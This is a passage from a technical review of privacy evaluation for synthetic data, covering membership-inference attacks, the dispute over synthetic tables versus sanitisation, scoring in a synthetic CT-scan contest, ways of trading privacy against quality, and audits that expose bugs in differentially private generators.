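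Chung and colleagues ran LiRA with mislabelled images, but only on LoRA, Textual Inversion and condensation because of the computation required. LoRA and Textual Inversion exposed individuals less than the DP-SGD baseline did. The team suspects that making three synthetic images from each real one weakens the trace of any single image, but they did not test other ratios.

Computing time is a serious obstacle to stronger attacks. One run of Textual Inversion on the X-rays took 18 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the 64 models that Aerni and colleagues recommend would take about 1,150 hours for a single setting. The simple attacks made it feasible to compare nine generators, but they can miss leaks that a stronger attack would find. The large leaks they found, such as those from SMP-LoRA and condensation, are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones.

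### Privacy gain and the case against synthetic tables

Whether synthetic data beat older ways of anonymising a table is more contested. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, set out to settle the question by measuring how much a person gains when an organisation publishes a protected table $S$ instead of the raw table $R$. For a target record $r$, the privacy gain is the drop in the attacker's advantage:

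$$\text{PG} = \text{Adv}(R, r) - \text{Adv}(S, r)$$

With the raw table, the attacker can look the person up, so the advantage is 1 and the gain is $1 - \text{Adv}(S, r)$. If an attack on the synthetic table has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, the advantage and the gain are both 0.5. A gain of 1 means that the attacker learns nothing about membership, and a gain of 0 means that the synthetic table protects the person no better than the raw table would.

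Stadler and colleagues trained each generator on 1,000 records from either Adult or a file of Texas hospital stays, then ran a shadow-model attack on ten people per dataset. Five were chosen at random, and five were outliers with rare categories or extreme values in numerical fields such as hospital charges. The random people had gains close to 1. Under one version of the attack, four of the five Texas outliers had average gains below 0.8 with all three generators that lacked formal privacy guarantees, and one had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN.

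They then compared synthetic data with a sanitisation procedure based on NHS England guidance. The procedure groups detailed categories, deletes records with rare values and caps numbers at the 95th percentile. It also enforces *k*-anonymity with $k = 10$, so every record must share its identifying details, such as age and sex, with at least nine others.

Sanitisation protected two of the Texas outliers well, probably because it was likely to delete them. The other three had privacy gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. BayNet, the Bayesian network, raised the gains of those three to at least 0.48, but lowered the gain of one of the well-protected outliers from 1.0 to 0.62. The sanitised data was more useful than the synthetic data for training a classifier to predict a patient's risk of death in five categories. The classifier was 72.2% accurate when trained on raw data, 70.5%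 on sanitised data, 68.0% on BayNet's data and 62.0% on data from its private version, PrivBayes, at ε = 10.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation. Their own figures are more mixed, because BayNet protected three outliers better and at least one worse, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. Their point about predictability is stronger, because an organisation can tell in advance which records sanitisation will delete, but not which traces a generator will keep.

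They also found that two differentially private generators failed to protect some outliers. At ε = 0.1, theory guarantees a gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The software had read each column's range and list of possible categories directly from the private data without adding noise, so one extreme patient could stretch a column's range and be visible in the output. When the team supplied the ranges and categories from outside the private data, most gains rose above the guaranteed level.

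### The re-analysis of 2024

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, reviewed the code and objected to several of these choices. They then ran their own comparison on the Texas data and reported the opposite result for BayNet, which beat sanitisation on both privacy and usefulness. The table shows where the two designs differ and which gives better evidence on each point.

| Choice | Stadler and colleagues | Sarmin and colleagues | Better evidence |
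|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member datasets | Random records | A similar outlier added to each one | In between |
| Capping extreme values | Only before sanitisation | Before both methods | Sarmin, for a fair comparison |
| Strength of sanitisation | k = 10 | k = 5, 10, 15 and 20 | Sarmin |
| Main attack | On the released table | On a classifier trained on it | Stadler, for a data release |
| People scored | Ten individuals | Mainly an average | Stadler |
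| Why private generators failed | Ranges read from private data | Datasets with different distributions | Stadler |

The most important argument is about non-members. Sarmin and colleagues say the random datasets contained no outliers like the target, so the attack only had to detect that some extreme patient was present. When they put a different outlier into every non-member dataset, false positives increased and the privacy gain rose sharply.

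Neither design is realistic. Suppose ten of the 50,000 patients in the population are as extreme as the target, and an attack always detects when such a patient is present. The gain is 0 if the non-member datasets never contain one, because the attack makes no mistakes, and 1 if they always do, because the attack can't tell whether the target is in the data. A random draw of 1,000 patients would include at least one of the ten about 18% of the time, which gives a gain of 0.18. For someone this unusual, the gain would be much closer to what Stadler and colleagues reported.

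Sarmin and colleagues support their objection with average hospital charges, which they say show that the random samples were unrepresentative. The accommodation charges do not support this claim, because the raw samples averaged between \$9,000 and \$11,000, and Sarmin and colleagues give the population average as about \$10,000.

Their argument about capping is stronger. BayNet divides each column into bins, and if one extreme bill stretches the range to \$5 million, 25 equal bins are each \$200,000 wide. Almost every patient falls into the lowest bin, and values spread evenly across it would average \$100,000. This probably explains why BayNet's accommodation charges averaged more than \$200,000 in the earlier study. Sanitisation avoided the problem because its input was capped. However, capping also removes much of what makes an outlier identifiable, so the later comparison shows that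 BayNet works well with capping, but doesn't show that it protects outliers by itself. Stadler and colleagues had deliberately left the outliers in because vendors promote synthetic data for studying rare cases such as fraud.

Differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, however strange that record is. Sarmin and colleagues' alternative explanation for its failures is therefore wrong. They argue that the guarantee assumes datasets with and without the target have the same distribution, and that an extreme outlier breaks this assumption.

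They also report an attack advantage of 0.75 against PrivBayes at ε = 0.1, which appears to violate the guarantee's limit of about 0.05. Either the software does not provide the guarantee, or the attack is detecting some difference between the two groups other than membership. Until someone finds out which, the same column is weak evidence that BayNet (advantage 0.65 to 0.71) leaks less than sanitisation (0.73 to 0.81).

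Their other privacy test, a modified version of the original attack on outliers, does favour synthetic data. The attack detected three of the five outliers after sanitisation at k = 10 and none in any synthetic table, though the test included a similar outlier in every non-member dataset.

On usefulness, BayNet reached 72% accuracy and sanitisation at k = 10 reached 65%, reversing their earlier order. Capping can explain BayNet's improvement but not why sanitisation did 5.5 points worse than before. The test patients may matter, since Stadler and colleagues tested on patients from the following year and Sarmin and colleagues tested on patients from the same pool.

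Sarmin and colleagues also note that 64% is close to what a classifier would score by always giving the most common answer. PATE-GAN and a tabular diffusion model had lower attack scores than BayNet but did no better than that. They therefore conclude only that at least one generator, but not all, beat sanitisation on each of their three datasets, and that an organisation would have to know in advance which one to choose.

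In *Privacy and Utility Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data for Machine Learning*, Hermsen and Mandal found that CTGAN does not learn properly from 1,000 records of Adult, so they consider privacy tests at that size unreliable. Dataset size also affects usefulness. In the experiments of Stadler and colleagues, the accuracy of PrivBayes at ε = 10 rose from 62.0% to 68.4% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 records. But a generator that has learned little can still expose someone, as CTGAN's privacy gain of almost zero shows, and many hospital datasets have no more than 1,000 records.

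### Later studies on patient data

Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, measured both privacy and usefulness. Their data record the activity of 978 genes in tumours from about 1,000 people with breast cancer and about 5,000 with various cancers. They measured usefulness as the F1 score of a classifier that predicts tumour type, expressed as a percentage of the score from real data.

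| Generator | Usefulness, breast cancer | Usefulness, several cancers | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | 98% | 99% | AUC up to 0.91 |
| Multivariate normal distribution | 100% | 100% | AUC up to 0.57 |
| DP-PGM, ε = 4 | 85% | 91% | Mostly near chance |
| Conditional VAE with DP, ε = 4 | 47% | 78% | Near chance |
| CTGAN | 33% | 9% | AUC near 0.5 |

The conditional VAE, which generates records for a chosen tumour type, produced data almost as good as real data, but an attacker could identify up to 92% of the records it was trained on at a false positive rate of 10%. CTGAN resisted attacks, probably because it learned almost nothing.

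The multivariate normal distribution has the best balance of privacy and usefulness in the table. It uses only the average activity of each gene and how pairs of genes vary together, so this task didn't need a complicated generator. But it offers no formal privacy guarantee, and its AUC of 0.57 is an average, so a few patients could still be exposed. DP-PGM, which builds its data from noisy summary statistics, has a formal guarantee and keeps most of the usefulness. But its synthetic breast cancer data contained no strongly correlated pairs of genes, so it would be useless for studying how genes work together.

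Some of the other attack figures in this study are inconsistent with each other. For a GAN and a diffusion model, Öztürk and colleagues report AUCs of at most 0.57 but true positive rates of up to 72% at a false positive rate of 10%. Any attack with a 72% true positive rate at that false positive rate has an AUC of at least 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The figures for the conditional VAE are consistent.

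*Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* (2026) also found a tradeoff between privacy and usefulness. Only two generators produced sufficiently useful data. Neither used differential privacy, and both had lower privacy ratings.

In *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic data with two levels of anonymisation, using the insurance records of 1,727 patients treated for blood clots. The strict version protected against an attacker who might know anything about a patient, and the lighter version protected only the details that an attacker in a controlled setting could plausibly know. Strict anonymisation removed 628 patients from the data and the lighter version removed 394, while the synthetic set was the same size as the original.

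The lighter anonymised version scored 0.86 for how much of the variety in the original records it kept, the synthetic data 0.44 and the strict anonymised version 0.14. Higher usefulness went with higher privacy risk. Whether synthetic data looked better or worse than anonymisation would therefore depend on which anonymised version an evaluator compared it with, a choice much like that of k in the Texas dispute. One author works for MOSTLY AI, whose software made the synthetic data.

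The team also repeated a published study of bleeding and death under two types of blood thinner. All the protected versions gave results similar to the original, but with more uncertainty. The team advises checking findings against the real data whenever possible.

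## How can attack success and quality be compared together?

Studies that report both privacy and quality usually find that one release is better on privacy and another on quality, so someone still has to choose. An evaluator can plot the releases and discard the clearly worse ones, trace a curve by varying the privacy setting, set a limit on either privacy or quality, require every release to pass a series of checks, or combine the measurements into one score. All five methods can be tried on the third subtask of the ImageCLEF contest on synthetic lung scans, which scored twelve releases on both privacy and quality.

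Andrei and colleagues gave the teams 10,000 real CT slices from 149 patients. Each team returned 5,000 synthetic slices and its trained generator. The organisers measured quality by FID, using a network trained on lung CT, so the values can be compared only within the contest. Releases with plausible anatomy mostly scored between 0.26 and 0.64.

### Four attacks and one privacy score

To measure privacy, the organisers ran four attacks and turned each result into a leakage score from 0 to 1. The brackets below mean that values under 0 count as 0 and values over 1 count as 1.

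The nearest-neighbour attack looks for near-copies. It compares the synthetic images' average distance to their nearest training slice, $\bar d_{\text{train}}$, with their average distance to the nearest slice from held-out patients, whom no team had seen:

$$\ell_1 = \left[1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{train}}}{\bar d_{\text{held}}}\right]_0^1$$

The membership attack scores each real slice by its closeness to the nearest synthetic one, and the organisers rescale its AUC so that chance gives 0:

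$$\ell_2 = \left[\frac{\text{AUC} - 0.5}{0.5}\right]_0^1$$

The patient re-identification attack averages the features of each training patient's slices into one point, then assigns every synthetic image to the patient whose point is most similar. Its score is the share of patients who receive at least one image:

$$\ell_3 = \frac{\text{training patients matched by at least one synthetic image}}{\text{all training patients}}$$

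The inversion attack uses the generator itself. It searches for the input that best reproduces a given real slice, and compares the average error on training slices, $e_{\text{train}}$, with the error on held-out slices, $e_{\text{held}}$:

$$\ell_4 = \left[\frac{1}{0.5}\cdot\frac{e_{\text{held}} - e_{\text{train}}}{e_{\text{held}}}\right]_0^1$$

The Privacy Preservation Score (PPS) is one minus the average of the four, so higher is better.

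The organisers' entry, made with the GAN StyleGAN2, shows how the PPS is calculated. Its images were on average 0.8717 times as far from the training slices as from the held-out ones, so $\ell_1$ is 0.128. The membership attack had an AUC of 0.6757, so $\ell_2$ is 0.351. Of the 149 patients, 135 received an image, so $\ell_3$ is 0.906. The generator reproduced training slices with 9.8% less error than held-out ones, and dividing that by 0.5 gives an $\ell_4$ of 0.196. The four values average 0.396, so the PPS is 0.604, as published.

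The table shows five of the twelve releases. A Morgan State University team made the small GAN, limiting the model's capacity and stopping training early. Ten releases came from a Georgia Tech team that used flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. For most of these releases, the team generated 20,000 candidates and kept 5,000, favouring varied images that were not too close to real ones.

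| Release | FID | Nearest neighbour | Membership | Re-identification | Inversion | PPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GAN | 3.236 | 0.021 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.909 |
| StyleGAN2 | 1.208 | 0.128 | 0.351 | 0.906 | 0.196 | 0.604 |
| Flow model, 100 epochs | 0.329 | 0.090 | 0.380 | 0.993 | 0.341 | 0.549 |
| Flow model, 100 epochs, filtered | 0.264 | 0.084 | 0.352 | 0.973 | 0.625 | 0.492 |
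| Flow model, 300 epochs | 0.339 | 0.146 | 0.592 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.358 |

The release with the best PPS has by far the worst FID, and the one with the best FID has a PPS below 0.5.

### Plotting the releases

One release dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. On a scatter plot of FID against PPS, the releases that no other release dominates form the Pareto frontier. *Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) uses the same test to compare settings for table generators.

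Of the twelve releases, only the first four in the table are on the frontier. The 300-epoch flow model is not, because the unfiltered 100-epoch one has a better FID and PPS. The plot's advantage is that it eliminates the other eight releases without anyone having to decide how much privacy a given amount of quality is worth.

Dominated releases are common because some choices reduce privacy without improving usefulness. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, found in a white paper that larger training sets improved both privacy and usefulness for synthetic tables, while larger models and very large synthetic samples could leak more with no meaningful gain in quality.

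However, being on the frontier is a low bar. Suppose a team had submitted 5,000 images of random noise from a generator trained on no patient data. The nearest-neighbour, membership and inversion attacks would fail. If all the images were matched to the same patient, the re-identification score would be 1/149 and the PPS would be 0.998. The noise would have the best privacy result and so be on the frontier. An exact copy of the training slices would also be on the frontier if the organisers had measured FID against those slices.

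The plot also doesn't show which differences are real. The FIDs of the 100-epoch and 300-epoch flow models differ by 0.01, and each comes from a single training run. When the quality axis is downstream accuracy, the choice of classifier can also move points. In *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data* (2025), the best classifier was a random forest for data from one GAN and a nearest-neighbour method for data from another.

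A Pareto comparison rules out fewer releases as axes are added. If each of the four attacks has its own axis alongside FID, a fifth release joins the frontier because it has the lowest nearest-neighbour score of any flow model. In *riskutility*, Templ and Thees present software that computes over 30 risk measures and marks the Pareto-optimal methods. With that many axes, almost any release would be best on at least one and so stay on the frontier.

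### The average or the worst attack

Averaging the attacks lets a good result on one hide a bad result on another. Suppose 500 of a release's 5,000 images were exact copies of different training slices, and the other images leaked nothing. The average distance to the training set would fall by about 10%, so $\ell_1$ would be 0.10. The membership attack would recognise 500 of the 10,000 training slices and guess at the rest, for an AUC of 0.525 and an $\ell_2$ of 0.05. Together, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ would lower the PPS by about 0.04, which is less than the gap between the two 100-epoch flow models in the table.

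A real attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the worst of the four scores is a more natural summary. If privacy is scored as one minus the worst leakage, the small GAN still scores 0.817, but StyleGAN2 falls from 0.604 to 0.094 and all ten flow models fall to 0.027 or less. By this measure, every release with plausible anatomy appears to leak almost completely.

Patient re-identification is the worst attack in all eleven cases, so the result depends on whether that score measures a leak. The Georgia Tech team's own paper, *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmed GANs 2026* (2026), interprets its scores of 0.97 to 1.00 as near-total leakage of patients' identities. However, the re-identification formula has no held-out term, even though Andrei and colleagues describe held-out patients as a control for all four attacks.

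### What a generator that leaks nothing would score

Imagine a generator that had learned general lung anatomy and nothing about any individual. The attack would still assign each of its 5,000 images to one of the 149 training patients, because it has no option to answer "none of them". If the images spread evenly, each patient would receive about 34, and the chance that a given patient received none would be

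$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{149}\right)^{5000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-15}.$$

The expected score is therefore 1, the maximum. Real images would not spread evenly, since some patients have more typical anatomy than others, but a patient matched to only one image in 1,000 would still have a 99.3% chance of being covered. The organisers call StyleGAN2's 90.6% coverage 135 times the chance level of 0.0067. That level, 1/149, is the chance that one image is matched to a given patient, not the share of patients that 5,000 images would cover.

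A bad release can also score well. If a hospital published 5,000 copies of one patient's scan, only that patient would be matched and the re-identification score would be 0.0067. The small GAN's images matched just 24 patients, probably because they had little variety.

Andrei and colleagues raise much the same doubt. They suggest that high coverage may result from training a good generator on a small group of patients, and they plan to study the attack further. A fair version would put an equal number of held-out patients in the pool and check whether the synthetic images matched the training patients more often than the held-out ones, as Platzer and Reutterer's holdout test does for distances. Until someone runs this test, a re-identification score near 1 is not evidence of a leak or proof that patients are safe.

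The missing baseline also distorts the PPS. A realistic generator that leaked nothing would score 0 on three attacks and about 1 on re-identification, for a PPS of 0.75, well below the small GAN's 0.909.

The next table recalculates the privacy scores of the four frontier releases. Higher is better in every column.

| Release | PPS | Worst of four attacks | Worst, without re-identification | Average of nearest-neighbour and membership |
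|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GAN | 0.909 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.898 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.604 | 0.094 | 0.649 | 0.760 |
| Flow model, 100 epochs | 0.549 | 0.007 | 0.620 | 0.765 |
| Flow model, 100 epochs, filtered | 0.492 | 0.027 | 0.375 | 0.782 |

The last column suits a hospital that publishes only the images, since the inversion attack needs the generator. This column reverses the order of the bottom three. The filtered flow model beats StyleGAN2 and the unfiltered flow model on both privacy and FID, so only two releases remain on the frontier. The filtered model was weak against inversion, and the Georgia Tech team suspects that this came from submitting an extra filtering network along with the generator. An evaluator therefore has to decide what will be published before choosing which attacks to include.

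### Tracing a curve

A scatter plot compares whichever releases are available, while a trade-off curve shows how much quality is lost at each step as one generator's privacy setting changes and everything else stays fixed.

Andrei and colleagues report a result from the contest that seems surprising. The Georgia Tech team trained some flow models with DP-SGD at ε = 5.64, a guarantee that covers single slices, although each patient supplied about 67. Private training raised the unfiltered model's PPS from 0.358 to 0.549 and also improved its FID from 0.339 to 0.329. According to the overview, the team credits gradient clipping, which may have kept a large network from overfitting.

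The team's paper explains the same figures differently. It lists the supposedly private runs as 100-epoch runs and the others as 300-epoch runs, attributes the difference to training length, and mentions differential privacy as something a future version might permit. The team cautions that it did not run a controlled test of training length. Because the two accounts conflict, these results are not good evidence that private training improves both privacy and quality. Stopping early is a plausible explanation on its own, since a model that trains for longer has more chance to memorise. Even if the organisers are right about the noise, two runs that may differ in more than one way are not enough to plot a curve of attack success against quality.

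Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) give a cleaner example in *PEARL*, a framework for vetting synthetic student records. They used a generator that counts how often one action follows another in students' online course activity, adds noise to the counts, and produces new sequences from them. They then measured how much of its performance a dropout classifier kept when it was trained on the synthetic data instead of the real data.

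| ε | Performance kept | Membership attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 0.491 |
| 5 | 96.1% | 0.488 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.485 |

Moving from ε = 10 to ε = 1 lowers quality by about 7.5 points, a loss that an institution can weigh against the stronger privacy guarantee. If the horizontal axis were the attack's AUC instead of ε, the three points would lie almost on a vertical line, and the setting with the weakest guarantee would look slightly safer than the others. A curve is informative only when its privacy measure changes with the privacy setting. The distance scores of Zuo and colleagues would be a poor choice for this axis because they did not improve consistently as ε fell.

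Curves also take a lot of computation, because each point needs at least one new generator. An institution that draws the curve from its private records and then picks a point has also used those records again. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) instead tests estimating the curve on public data or on artificial stand-ins for public data. Ordinary public data gave the best or second-best estimate in the vast majority of cases, and the stand-ins gave a reasonable approximation.

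### Setting a limit on one side

An evaluator can instead set a maximum acceptable risk and choose the highest-quality option within it. Comparing accuracy at the same ε follows this approach, and comparing attack scores at equal accuracy applies the same idea with quality fixed. *Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis* favours choosing under a risk limit over an overall ranking because the most useful settings in its results tended to be the riskiest.

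A limit is easy to explain and can match a legal or ethical requirement, but a small change in it can change which release is chosen. With a minimum PPS of 0.54, the unfiltered flow model has the best FID among the eligible contest releases, at 0.329. With a minimum of 0.55, that model narrowly fails, and the best eligible release is StyleGAN2, whose FID is almost four times as high. With a minimum of 0.61, only the small GAN is eligible.

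Any flaw in the score also affects the limit. A minimum PPS of 0.8 would exclude the realistic generator that leaks nothing, which scores 0.75. A limit on quality works better here. Keeping only models within the organisers' range for plausible anatomy, up to an FID of 0.64, leaves nine flow models, and the unfiltered 100-epoch one has the highest PPS.

### Requiring every check to pass

Meng and colleagues extend limits to several properties at once. They argue that reporting privacy and usefulness side by side doesn't settle whether a particular dataset is fit to release. A dataset can pass a privacy test and predict well overall, yet contain no students who withdrew, which makes it useless for finding students at risk. Their framework approves a release only if it passes every check that applies to it:

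1. **Validity.** They shuffle the labels that say who was a member and rerun the attack. The average AUC has to stay within 0.10 of chance, or the test itself is faulty.
2. **Privacy.** A nearest-neighbour membership attack must have an AUC of at most 0.55, and no synthetic record may exactly match a real one.
3. **Usefulness.** Classifiers trained on the synthetic data and tested on real data must learn something, and every outcome group must still be present.
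4. **Fit for the task.** Data on sequences of activity, for example, must preserve enough of the order to train a model that depends on it.

For one dataset, a fairness check also measures how well a classifier finds withdrawn students in different groups. A ledger records the reason for every rejection, and each approval covers only the dataset tested, not others from the same generator.

Of 96 combinations of dataset, generator, ε and random seed, 12 passed. Privacy caused the most failures (45), followed by usefulness (34), and some combinations failed more than one check. Some releases failed the task check even though they appeared excellent. One generator discarded the order of students' activities, yet a sequence model trained on its output scored 130% of what it scored with real data. Meng and colleagues treated this as an artefact of simplified labels and rejected the data. Models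 that predict a student's next answer had an F1 score of about 0.61 when trained on real exercise records and exactly 0 when trained on synthetic ones.

Unlike a ranking, a set of checks can reject every release. In the CT contest, the AUC limit of 0.55 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ of 0.10, and all twelve releases exceed that limit. The small GAN comes closest, with an AUC of 0.59. Under this rule the hospital would publish none of them, whereas under the frontier it could choose among four candidates.

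All the judgement still goes into choosing the thresholds, and Meng and colleagues say that theirs are specific to their study. Some are lenient, since for nine of the twelve approvals they report only that retained performance was above zero, so a dataset that lost most of its predictive value could pass. Others may be too strict for small datasets. Their smallest dataset has 101 students, and if half were members, chance alone would push the AUC above 0.55 for about one leak-free release in five. The privacy failures also came mainly from the settings with the lowest ε, where the guarantee is strongest, so the attack may be detecting something other than membership.

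The validity check cannot settle that question, because shuffling the labels breaks any link between the score and the two groups, including a link caused by a difference unrelated to training. The check also does not replace a positive control.

A privacy check without a baseline can flag harmless data as risky. To demonstrate their software, Templ and Thees drew 500 artificial people at random, independently of the 500 "real" ones, and tested whether each shared their age, sex, education and region with at least four others. All 500 failed, and the software printed a high-risk warning about records that could be directly identified, even though the records contained no one's data. Templ and Thees explain that this is expected with only 500 people and 2,040 possible combinations.

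### Merging everything into one score

Leaderboards use single scores because they give a clear winner. *PSyGenTAB* (2026), a method for generating clinical tables, uses one weighted score for usefulness and another for privacy. Its privacy score combines the distance to closest record, the distance ratio and a count of duplicates. Yao and colleagues found that these kinds of measure could all miss a leak, so combining them adds little protection.

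Merging privacy with quality is harder because FID and PPS have different units. A common solution is to rescale FID so that the worst release gets 0 and the best gets 1, then take a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot \text{PPS} + (1 - w)\cdot\frac{3.236 - \text{FID}}{3.236 - 0.264}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on privacy. The unfiltered 100-epoch flow model has a rescaled FID of 0.978, so its score with equal weights is (0.549 + 0.978) / 2, or 0.764. The table shows the winner under different weights and units.

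| Rule | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Flow, unfiltered (0.764) | Flow, filtered (0.746) |
| 75% weight on privacy | Small GAN (0.681) | Flow, unfiltered (0.656) |
| 25% weight on privacy | Flow, filtered (0.873) | Flow, unfiltered (0.871) |
| Equal weights, logarithm of FID | Flow, filtered (0.746) | Flow, unfiltered (0.731) |
| Equal weights, small GAN left out | Flow, filtered (0.746) | Flow, unfiltered (0.740) |

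The scans and attacks are the same in every row. In the last row, removing a release outside the top two changes the winner. That release, the small GAN, had a very poor FID, which stretched the scale and made the difference between the two flow models look tiny. Removing it shrinks the scale, so the same difference counts for about three times as much.

The PPS itself depends on similar hidden choices. A leakage of 0.2 means an AUC of 0.6 for the membership attack, but a 10% lower reconstruction error for the inversion attack. No one has shown that these two results are equally harmful to a patient. If the organisers had divided the inversion gap by 1 instead of 0.5, every inversion score would halve, and the filtered flow model's PPS would rise from 0.492 to 0.570.

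A weighted average can also rule out a reasonable choice. StyleGAN2 is on the frontier, but it does not rank first under the formula above at any value of $w$. The filtered flow model ranks first when $w$ is below about 0.28, the unfiltered one from there to about 0.73, and the small GAN above that. Yet a hospital that needed a PPS of at least 0.6 and the best images available at that level would choose StyleGAN2.

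## Is an attack still worth running when the release is differentially private?

Differential privacy limits how well any attack can succeed against any record, including attacks that no one has invented yet, so an organisation that trains its generator with a small ε has a good reason not to run any. An attack tests only one procedure on the records that an evaluator chose, so a result of 51% accuracy does not lower the 73% limit on accuracy that comes with ε = 1. To run an attack, the evaluator also has to hold back real records that could have trained the generator, or plant artificial ones that may make the synthetic data worse. A reassuring score may tempt the organisation to accept a larger ε.

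Like most papers in its field, the benchmark by Gong and colleagues runs no attack, although it has seven measures of fidelity and usefulness.

Some papers add an attack as a formality. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) includes one so that readers can compare its method with earlier ones that had no privacy guarantee. In this method, several organisations produce one synthetic set together. Each uses a public model to turn its images into short lists of numbers, then adds these up for each class. A server combines the totals, adds noise, draws new lists of numbers from a normal distribution for each class, and turns them into images.

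The attack had an AUC of 0.501. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier trained on the synthetic images was about 62% accurate at ε = 10, the team's default, and about 25% at ε = 1. Without noise, its accuracy would have been about 65%.

At ε = 10, the guarantee still allows an attacker to be right more than 99.99% of the time, so running an attack can still be informative. The AUC adds little here, though, because each class pools roughly 950 images and one image barely changes a total that large. The attack might well have scored 0.50 without any noise, so the result is weak evidence that the noise protected anyone.

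### Bugs in private generators

Relying on ε also means trusting that the software achieves it. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six programs that generate private tables, two for each of three methods. PrivBayes is the private Bayesian network, MST builds records to match noisy summary tables, and DPWGAN is a GAN trained with noise. All three methods did well in a 2018 contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, where experts checked the code and the proofs.

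Four of the six programs read each column's list of categories directly from the private records. Stadler and colleagues had already reported this error in software for PrivBayes and for PATE-GAN, another private generator, and the PrivBayes library still had it. An attack that used only the released table reached an AUC of at least 0.95 against all four. One of the DPWGAN programs also reused its random seed on every run, so its noise was always the same and gave no protection.

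The table shows three other errors. The measured ε is a lower bound with 95% confidence, so for a correct program it should rarely exceed the stated ε.

| Program | Stated ε | Measured ε | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPWGAN, contest version, one record per training step | 0.1 | 35.8 | Length of training depends on the exact number of records |
| DPWGAN, contest version, one record per training step | 0.4 | 34.9 | Same |
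| PrivBayes, older version of the library | 1 | 2.03 | Too little noise |
| PrivBayes, older version of the library | 2 | 3.92 | Same |
| PrivBayes, later version | 4 | 4.62 | Preparation of the data without noise |

The contest reviewers had missed the DPWGAN error. For small values of ε, the program used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training. Adding one person changed the number of training steps, and the attacker could see the effect in the synthetic table. Attacks with access to the model did not reveal a large violation, even though they had more access, because they targeted the network that judges records and the error mainly affected the network that produces them.

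Distance to the closest record was a poor way to find these errors. In 24 tests on ordinary data, the counting-query attack detected 16 violations and a distance-based attack detected seven. In the nine cases that only the counting-query attack caught, its AUC was at least 0.95, while the distance-based attack's was about 0.5.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the errors to the developers in February 2024. By May, one library had added a warning, but the latest version of the DPWGAN program with the fixed seed still had both errors.

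### What a tight audit takes

An audit is tight if the measured ε comes close to the true one. A loose audit can still catch a fixed random seed, which destroys the guarantee completely. Only a tight audit can catch an error like the one in the older PrivBayes library, where the true ε was about twice the stated value.

Annamalai and colleagues needed extreme conditions to get tight results. They trained generators on only two records, with and without a target person, because one person has the most influence on a tiny dataset. For some programs they also cut the table to three columns, or put the target in one dataset once and in the other twice. Each audit used 10,000 generators, with 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to score it.

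At a stated ε of 4, the results depended on what the attacker could see:

| Program | Attack on the released table | Attack with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, commercial version | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST, later version | 0 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN, contest version | 0 | 3.02 |

For DPWGAN, the attacker also had to replace the target's contribution to each training step with an artificial one that is easy to detect. Another comparison in the same paper gives 3.35, 3.22 and 2.88 for what appear to be the same three tests, so differences of about 0.1 mean little.

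The two zeros may mean that drawing a table from a generator hides much of what the generator has stored, in which case publishing only the table is safer than ε suggests. Or the attack on the tables may have been too weak. The proof can't show which explanation is right, because it bounds the leakage from the trained generator and applies the same ε to anything drawn from it.

Tight audits are practical for tables. Training the 10,000 generators took between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on a 32-core server, depending on the program. For an image generator that takes an hour to train, the same audit would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year on one machine. A hospital could instead run the same training code on a few tiny images with a very small network, since a mistake in the noise or the privacy accounting would probably show up there too.

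In principle, such a test can also catch errors in the proof, like the one Gong and colleagues report in DP-Promise. Reading the proof is still the surer way to find them, because a gap in a proof does not always cause a leak large enough to measure.

### When ε is too large to promise much

There is less reason to skip an attack as ε grows. Amin and colleagues note that organisations often choose privacy budgets so large that the formal guarantee is meaningless. The organisations argue that the noise still helps in practice, which only an attack can test.

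Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ran such a test on a language model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. They generated the canaries with the original model at a high "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The canaries therefore looked like emails but were unusual enough for the model to memorise. The team then fine-tuned the model with DP-SGD and a tiny amount of noise.

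The parameter μ measures leakage. Telling members from non-members is as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 1.35, an attacker can find 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. At μ = 7, the attacker is almost always right.

The proof for this model gave a μ of about 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often each email entered training. Both values are meaningless as guarantees, and the attack was more informative. Only the high-temperature canaries gave a μ above 1.35, so an audit with any of the older types would have missed the leak.

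The team also stopped training earlier and compared models trained with and without noise for the same number of steps. The noise clearly reduced the measured leakage, although the proven μ was still about 9,300. In this case, an attack could measure a benefit that the guarantee was too loose to reflect.

### Which datasets the guarantee compares

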